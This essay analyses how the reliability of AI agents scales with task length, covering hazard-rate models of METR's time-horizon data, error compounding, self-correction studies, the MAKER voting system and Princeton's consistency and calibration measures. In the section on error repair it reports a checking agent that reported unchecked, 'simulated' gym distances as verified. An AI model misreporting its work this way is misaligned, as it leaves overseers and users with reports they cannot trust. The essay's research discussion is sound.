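The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The risk of failure compounds with each minute of human work a task requires, just as it does with each step in a multi-step task. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours has about a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. It completes half of all 16-hour tasks but only a quarter of 32-hour tasks, which span two half-lives.

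To find the horizon at any other success rate p, solve for t and divide by the 50% horizon:

t_p / t₅₀ = ln p / ln 0.5

The ratio is 0.32 for 80% success and 0.0145, or about 1/69, for 99%. Each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten, because ln p is very close to −(1 − p) when p is near 1.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio at 80% was 0.25, which is within the margin of error of the curve's prediction. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal test.

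Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so their success rate would be 0.4% if the hazard were constant. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but under his own model, each doubling squares it.) Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the average may mix stronger and weaker workers.

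### How long one more nine takes

If horizons keep growing, AI systems will eventually complete tasks as long as today's 50% horizon with 99% reliability. Under a constant hazard, this requires the 99% horizon to grow 69-fold, which is 6.1 doublings, or just over two years at four months per doubling. Reaching 99.9% reliability requires another tenfold gain, which is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Ord used the older seven-month doubling time and estimated two years for each added nine.

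These gains reduce errors only if the tasks stay the same length. On a fixed short task, the failure rate would halve every four months, which outpaces growth in N × C if N × C takes longer than that to double. But if owners double the length of the tasks each time the horizon doubles, for example by moving agents from one-hour jobs to two-hour jobs, agents fail just as often as before. If the longer jobs also have higher stakes, expected harm rises.

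### Falling hazard rates

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale, s, stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape, k, describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k = 1, as in Ord's original model, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but k had hardly changed over the years.

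A flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it, so Ord didn't count the better fit as decisive. The consistency across models persuaded him. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. That pattern suggests an unusually low k, yet the model's estimated k was similar to that of other agents. He thought noise might explain the mismatch.

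A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for very long tasks it is. For a given 50% horizon, though, it means that more of the failures come early, so agents do worse on short tasks. The new ratio is the old one raised to the power 1/k:

t_p / t₅₀ = (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

The table applies both models to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Each wait is the time the horizon at that success rate would take to reach 16 hours if it doubled every four months.

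| Success rate | Horizon, constant hazard | Wait | Horizon, Weibull with k = 0.6 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 7 months | 2 hours 25 minutes | 11 months |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 11 months | 42 minutes | 18 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 24 months | 50 seconds | 41 months |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 38 months | 1 second | 63 months |

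Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours falls between the two columns, closer to the Weibull figure. The two models' horizons differ by a factor of two at 80% reliability and by a factor of 17 at 99%. Under the Weibull curve, each additional nine of reliability eventually divides the horizon by 46 instead of ten, and takes about 22 months to reach instead of 13.

The choice of hazard curve could decide whether total harm rises or falls. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the failure rate on a fixed short task halves every 6.7 months, compared with every four months under a constant hazard. If N × C doubles every six months, expected harm falls under the constant hazard and slowly rises under the Weibull curve.

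METR's logistic curve, a third candidate, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord says its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. If that ratio held for the 16-hour agent, its 99% horizon would be about 17 minutes under the logistic curve and 50 seconds under the Weibull. The curves nearly coincide where agents succeed about half the time, so results from that range can't show which one is right. Ord slightly favors the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

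### One curve, several explanations

METR plots success across many different tasks, some of which are harder than others of the same length, so even a perfectly measured curve would not show what happens within a task.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour of human work, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The agent then succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 62% of two-hour tasks and 51% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant chance of failure per hour, 75% at one hour would mean only about 31% at four. The agent's chance of failure per hour is constant within each task, but the easy tasks keep the average success rate up, so an analyst who fitted a single curve would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on.

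OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the company's own research. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length squared the success rate, 46% would fall to about 21%. The smaller drop may be partly because the work was so varied. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

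*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the overall curve gives little information about how the hazard changes within a task. Its model gives each task its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task. Under this model, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is only a lower limit on the true shape within tasks, which could be 0.6, 1 or 2, each with a different spread of difficulty. In one simulation where the hazard within every task was constant, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the value Hamilton found for most agents.

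Zhao derives that, for METR's logistic curve, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is three hours and its 50% horizon is 16 hours, so its curve is consistent with all three.

If the hazard falls as a job goes on, a reviewer with limited time should check the agent's early work most closely. If it rises, the later work needs more attention, and splitting a long job into shorter ones with a check between them becomes more valuable.

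### Comparing two runs of the same task

Repeated runs hold the missing information, because two attempts at one task face the same difficulty. Suppose that the hazard is constant within every task. Getting through a one-hour task twice is then exactly as hard as getting through an equally difficult two-hour task once. So the chance that two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks should equal the chance that a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. In Zhao's model, the tasks for the single run must be longer by a factor of

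2^(1/k)

If k is 0.5, they must be four times as long, and if k is 2, only 1.4 times.

As a rough example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If those last tasks were coin flips, one run would succeed half the time and two runs would both succeed 42% of the time. With the steepness that Zhao estimates for GPT-5's curve, a single run would have a 42% chance on tasks about 1.35 times as long. A constant hazard would make that figure double, so the result suggests that the hazard rises within tasks.

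Zhao makes the comparison properly, using METR's public records of individual runs. No model's 95% interval lies entirely on the side of a falling hazard. In the older data set, the intervals for all five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes lie entirely on the side of a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Results for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way point to a rising hazard, but when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR had timed people, this is true of none of the ten models tested.

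These results assume that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, that the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same at every length, and that the logistic curve correctly describes the overall results. METR's data can't confirm any of these assumptions. A broken server could violate the first by making several runs fail together, so Zhao compared runs that METR had started in separate batches. The work is a recent preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code.

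Even if the assumptions hold, a one-hour task may not resemble the first hour of a longer one. Tasks that take people longer may be disproportionately harder for agents, which would produce the same numbers even if the hazard didn't rise during a task. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test one task at several lengths, as some step-by-step experiments do. Zhao's paper removes the main support for the claim that hazards fall within tasks, but doesn't firmly establish that they rise.

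A constant hazard within each task would not be enough to support Ord's 14-minute figure for the 99% horizon. Someone who gives an agent a random short task needs to know how often it fails on such tasks, whatever the cause. If a few short tasks are unusually hard, they keep that failure rate high and the 99% horizon short.

### Which tasks an 80% horizon describes

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also complicate the 80% horizon. Jonas Moss, whose analysis Zhao summarizes, allows each task to be harder or easier than its length suggests. An agent's chance of completing a typical three-hour task then differs from its average success rate over all three-hour tasks. The curve of average success against task length is flatter, because the average includes some tasks the agent nearly always passes and some it nearly always fails. The 50% horizon is nearly the same on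 both curves, but the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten.

A manager who delegates every task that arrives should use the average curve, since some of the tasks will be difficult. The curve for a typical task suits a manager who can recognize unusually hard work and hold it back. Nguyen and Fithian found, according to Zhao, that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's records were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore probably fail it again, so retrying gains little. A manager who could spot those tasks beforehand could avoid many of the failures, though METR doesn't test whether anyone can.

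Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's logistic curve that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve, shared by 26 AI systems, that predicted results on held-out tasks better. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

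The flat stretch is a particular problem at high reliability. Ord's original model and the logistic curve put the 16-hour agent's 99% horizon at 14 to 17 minutes, in the middle of that stretch. Because success hardly changes with task length there, a small error in the measured success rate can move the horizon a long way. For example, an agent that scores 98.9% on five-minute tasks and 98.8% on 25-minute tasks has a 99% horizon below five minutes. If its true rates were 0.3 percentage points higher, its horizon would be above 25 minutes.

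### Measuring a 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks, a flawless agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

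By the rule of three, an agent would have to pass 300 different tasks of about the same length without a failure to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. Running each task six times doesn't make up for the shortage, because runs of the same task so often have the same result.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and an automatic score. In October 2026, five months after METR had put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, agents still completed fewer than half of OpenAI's internal tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. This is only a rough comparison, because the agents and the tasks differ. OpenAI's agents were improving quickly: their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, higher than their March rate of 23% on tasks half as long. But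 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on the same data, finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If so, high reliability on real work is improving more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, which doubled every 212 and 213 days in the original data. That is reasonable, but planning also requires a starting point. METR's data fix the curve best where agents succeed about half the time and are weakest at the high success rates that critical uses need. An industrial shutdown function at SIL 3 may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and at that success rate the two columns in the table give the 16-hour agent a horizon of 83 seconds or one second. Even a company that accepts one failure in 100 on hour-long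 jobs can't plan with much confidence, because if horizons double every four months, it would have to wait about seven months if the logistic curve is right and about two years if the Weibull is.

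## Tasks of many steps: when errors accumulate and when they are corrected

METR's records mix easy and hard tasks, so they can't show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works. Experiments that control the number of steps come closer to an answer. They also test a well-known objection to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it.

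### LeCun's argument

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at New York University that such models were "doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

This is the compounding formula with tokens as steps. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, a 5,000-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which LeCun added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

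LeCun's slide included the proviso "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. When Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself, LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). On that view, e is small for familiar questions and large for unfamiliar ones, so a model has no single error rate.

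Only errors that the model never repairs count toward e. A model might write that 17 × 24 is 418, then check the multiplication and change it to 408. That slip doesn't count, because the model could still reach a correct answer. For this reason, Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats it as an empirical question whether errors stay independent and permanent once a system can check its own output.

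### Small gains buy long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If each step fails with probability p and any error ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 690 steps. Even an improvement from 99% to 99.5%, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, doubles the number of steps to 138. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the tasks that models can finish keep getting longer.

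### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They wanted to measure only how well models carry out a plan, so they supplied the plan and the knowledge it required. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (37) and "chair" (−12), the correct totals are 37 and 25.

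Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A 50% chance corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Larger models completed more turns without a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

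Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each addition against the model's own previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Adding errors to the history reduced it further. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse when it contained errors.

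Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to write plausible continuations of text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it makes failed runs worse without reducing the chance of a flawless run. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions with a 1% error rate, which rises to 10% after its first error. The chance of a flawless run is 37% with or without the rise, but the expected number of errors goes from one to about 4.3. Expected harm increases in proportion if every error does the same harm.

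The effect can be avoided. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. For models that don't write out their reasoning, deleting old answers from the history helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

Thinking also made much longer tasks possible. When the researchers put many words into one turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% reliability, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula above, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. This test is easier than a task in which each step depends on the one before, because a model can add numbers in groups. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their test necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

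### Do longer tasks fail as the formula predicts?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested models on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths, and ran each task three times on each of ten open-weight models. The basic setup and a second one with a notepad came to 23,392 runs in total. The table gives averages for the basic setup. The last three columns show scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit for finishing part of a task.

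| Time a person would need | Tasks fully completed | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Performance fell sharply in software but hardly at all in document processing. How long a task takes a person is a poor guide here to how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

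Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because a confused agent stays confused. They base this on two of the weaker models, but eight of the ten models did better than independent errors would predict. For one of the two weaker models, they treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as a short one, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%. Its actual rate was 22%. The same calculation for the average of all ten models predicts 34%, and the actual average was 50.5%.

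That doesn't show that errors are independent, or that agents recover from them, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can keep the average up, as in METR's data. They also found that the share of runs by the model GLM-4.5 Air that ended before completing even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. An agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate errors, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start.

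A more controlled study seems to show accuracy falling during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analyzed 10,664 runs of nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a string. The compounding formula fitted success rates across task lengths better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In long runs, though, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

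That drop would rule out a constant error rate if earlier errors didn't affect a step's score, but Mittal doesn't define step accuracy. An account balance that is wrong at step five can make every later balance wrong, even if the model does all the later sums correctly. If a model had a constant 2% chance of error at each of 30 steps, and a step counted as correct only if it and every earlier step were correct, the average score would fall from 90% over the first ten steps to 60% over the last ten. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update separately, which makes their evidence for a rising error rate stronger.

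Mittal's hardest task made agents follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B succeeded every time with two links and 67% of the time with eight. At a constant error rate per link, it would have succeeded about 45% of the time with 16 links, but it never did, so the error rate seems to rise on longer chains. But the results are rough, because each seems to come from about 15 runs, and one small model did better with 16 links than with four. The study's projections for real work are weaker still. They use an average accuracy of 0.61 per step to predict 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%.

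Mittal found that trimming an agent's history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that removing it helped. The two results are compatible if trimming removed information that Mittal's agents still needed. Khanal and colleagues instead gave agents a notepad, which improved no model's score on the longer tasks and lowered the scores of six of the ten models.

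### Do agents repair their errors?

If an agent errs on a share p of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors before they do damage, its rate of lasting errors falls to p × (1 − r). An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten errors has an even chance of completing about 690 steps, instead of 69 without repairs. Its recovery has the same effect as raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9%, as long as the repairs don't introduce new errors.

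It is hard to establish how often agents do this on real tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first serious error typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those (88%), agents saw this evidence but didn't act on it. Usually they never mentioned it, but in 19 runs they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

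Detecting a problem did not help much. Agents or checking tools detected one in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error in any run. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck again. Returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was already in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

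The 88% describes only failed runs, so it is not the share of all errors that agents ignore. The sample leaves out every run in which an agent noticed an error in time and went on to succeed. Suppose agents make a detectable error in 1,000 runs, repair it in 900 and fail in the other 100. A study of only those 100 failures would find that agents almost never acted on the evidence of an error, although they repaired 90% of their errors.

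The labels are uncertain too. Anthropic's Claude read the runs and filled in a form for each, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how often people would agree with it. In 59% of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, the step Claude marked as the start of the error was within one step of the mistake human reviewers chose as decisive. Some disagreement is natural, because where an error starts and which mistake was decisive are slightly different questions.

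The study does show how one early error can use up a run. In an example from another data set, an agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A per-step error rate is a poor description of this kind of failure because most of the failed steps follow from one false belief.

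The kinds of errors also change as tasks get longer. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. As tasks lengthened, bad plans and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures. An AI model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a test set of 40 runs. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore miss mistakes that appear only when an agent has to follow a long plan and remember many instructions.

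Outside evidence seems to help agents recover from errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that asking a model to correct its own reasoning does not reliably help without something external to check it against. A coding agent can run tests and see them fail, but an agent that writes a market forecast has no such test, so its errors are more likely to last.

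### A million moves without an error

If agents are bad at repairing old errors, they could instead catch each error before the next step depends on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to do this. The paper tests MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models had managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate fell sharply.

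MAKER calls a model separately for each move. The prompt contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats each call several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other.

To see why this works, suppose that each vote is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and switch every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so its probability is lower by a factor of (p / (1 − p))ᵏ. Every winning sequence for the right answer has a counterpart like this, so the chance that the wrong answer wins is

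pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ) ≈ pᵏ

where the approximation holds for small p. In other words, requiring a lead of k votes multiplies the number of nines by k. If a model errs once in 1,000 calls, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move. The chance of any error in a million moves is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would make about 1,000 errors.

The number of calls needed per move rises slowly as the task gets longer. Three votes settle almost every move, so the system needs about three times as many calls as it would without voting. A task of a billion moves would need a lead of only four for the same chance of success. Even a model that is wrong on one call in ten would have about a 98% chance of completing the million moves if the system required a lead of eight.

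Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with a lead of three, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Every move was correct. This was a single run on a puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve, as they acknowledge, but it shows that an unreliable model can complete a very long task.

### What voting requires

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The designers knew the steps in advance and gave every model call a correct strategy, and a short description of the disks gives the next call all the information it needs. In most office work, deciding on the steps is part of the job, and voting on each step can't fix a bad plan.

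Steps must also be small for voting to work. If each vote covered a block of 10,000 moves, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves would get a block right only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the right answer would rarely appear twice. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn.

Counting votes requires answers that a program can compare. A program can easily check whether two Hanoi moves match, but two good replies to a customer may not share a sentence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether answers mean the same thing. Its mistakes would add to the system's error rate. The vote also has to come before the action, because voting can't reverse a payment that an agent has already sent.

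Independence between errors is the hardest condition to verify. In an early test, the model ran twice on 10,000 steps and got no step wrong both times. By the rule of three, this is compatible with shared errors on up to 0.03% of steps, or about 315 in the full puzzle. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

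MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding any response that was too long or in the wrong format, since such responses were often signs of confusion. The error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten once a response passed roughly 700 tokens. Because these responses were rare, discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it made two wrong votes on the same step less common.

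On a step where the model is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If one step in 100,000 were like this, a million-move task would contain about ten of them and would almost certainly fail. For the task to have a 50% chance of finishing, no more than about one step in 1.5 million could be like this. Using different models for the votes would help only if they did not make the same mistakes.

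## Customer-service and web agents: whether reliability rises with accuracy

Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers removes its random errors but not the ones it makes every time, and an average success rate doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 80% of requests. The first always fails on the same fifth, such as bookings paid for with a voucher. The second has a one-in-five chance of failing on any request. The first agent's owner can send voucher bookings to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The second agent's owner can't tell which requests to send to a person, and two customers with identical cases may get different answers.

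Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed measures to tell such agents apart. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their data support this conclusion much better for some kinds of reliability than for others.

### Consistency and pass^k

To measure consistency, testers run each task several times. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is

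(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if the agent passes it four times and 0.04 if it passes three times. The first agent above scores 1 on every task, and the second scores 0.36 if it passes each task four times in five. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, because the score depends only on how much the runs agree.

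A measure called pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. For five attempts, it is 80% for the first agent and 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the second. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, which is 80% for the first agent and 99.97% for the second. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five solutions and keep one that works, but an airline with five customers who make the same request should look at pass^k, since each customer gets only one attempt. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also recommend reporting how often all k attempts succeed.

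Consistency alone does not reduce expected harm. If five requests arrive at random from a large, varied pool, each agent has a 33% chance of getting all five right. The first agent does less harm only if its owner learns which requests it fails and sends them elsewhere.

### What Princeton tested

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided the dimensions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

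| Dimension | Question | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcome consistency |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy on reworded requests divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Discrimination: how often it is more confident about a random success than about a random failure |
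| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance: the share of tasks without a violation |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In the other, τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking or issue a refund, and the agent passes only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should.

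The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. In some of the faulty tasks, the expected answer was to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids canceling, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. Such errors make a good agent look wrong and overconfident. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rises from 52.8% on the original tasks to 71.8% on the remaining 26, and its predictability score rises from 0.56 to 0.78.

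Rabanser and colleagues say they ran each task five times. They also reworded each request in five ways, injected faults into the agents' tools and changed the format of the data. But the published τ-bench scores fit three runs per task. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, which is three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would be 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%.

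### Fewer hopeless tasks, but nearly as many unpredictable ones

With three runs, any task with mixed results has an outcome consistency of 1/9. The average consistency therefore gives the number of mixed tasks, and the accuracy then narrows down how many tasks the agent always passed. The table applies this method to the τ-bench scores on three of the project's web pages: Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

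| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks passed every time | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed every time | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

Outcome consistency hardly rose, mainly because Claude 3 Haiku already failed consistently. But the share of tasks passed all three times rose from at most 12% to about 70%. An airline would consider that a large gain in reliability, yet outcome consistency barely reflects it.

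But the number of unpredictable tasks barely fell, which supports Rabanser and colleagues' view that inconsistency persists. GPT-5.5 completed 23 or 24 of the tasks at least once, and it failed at least once on five of those. Three runs also understate the inconsistency, because a task that an agent passes 80% of the time will give the same result in all three runs about half the time. GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 81% of tasks, close to the 83% in METR's records of repeated runs.

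Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's summary page, averages the scores over both tests. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80 for consistency. The least consistent agent succeeds about half the time, the success rate that leaves the most room for mixed results. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

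Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the test settings. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where they could. They ran reasoning models at their defaults because that setting wasn't available. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, so the extra randomness may hide some improvement.

These consistency scores replace an earlier set. Four readers noticed that the formula in the preprint gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so a task with four successes in five attempts scored the same as one with three. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used that formula to get the 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in *New Paper*.

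### Agents know their average but not their failures

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The chatbot did not indicate that its answer might be unreliable. An agent that could detect uncertain cases could pass them to a person and handle the rest alone.

To measure calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches actual success rates, the Princeton group asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration improved clearly on τ-bench, where stated confidence was off by an average of about 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, 27 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5.

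An agent can be well calibrated without knowing which tasks it has failed, for instance by claiming 80% confidence every time and succeeding on 80% of tasks. The predictability score is meant to capture both abilities. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with accuracy a that always stated a as its confidence would score

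1 − a(1 − a)

GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.837 if it had reported its average success rate as its confidence on every task. It actually scored 0.844, so its task-by-task confidence was hardly more useful than that average. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, lower than the 0.761 it would have scored by repeating its own average.

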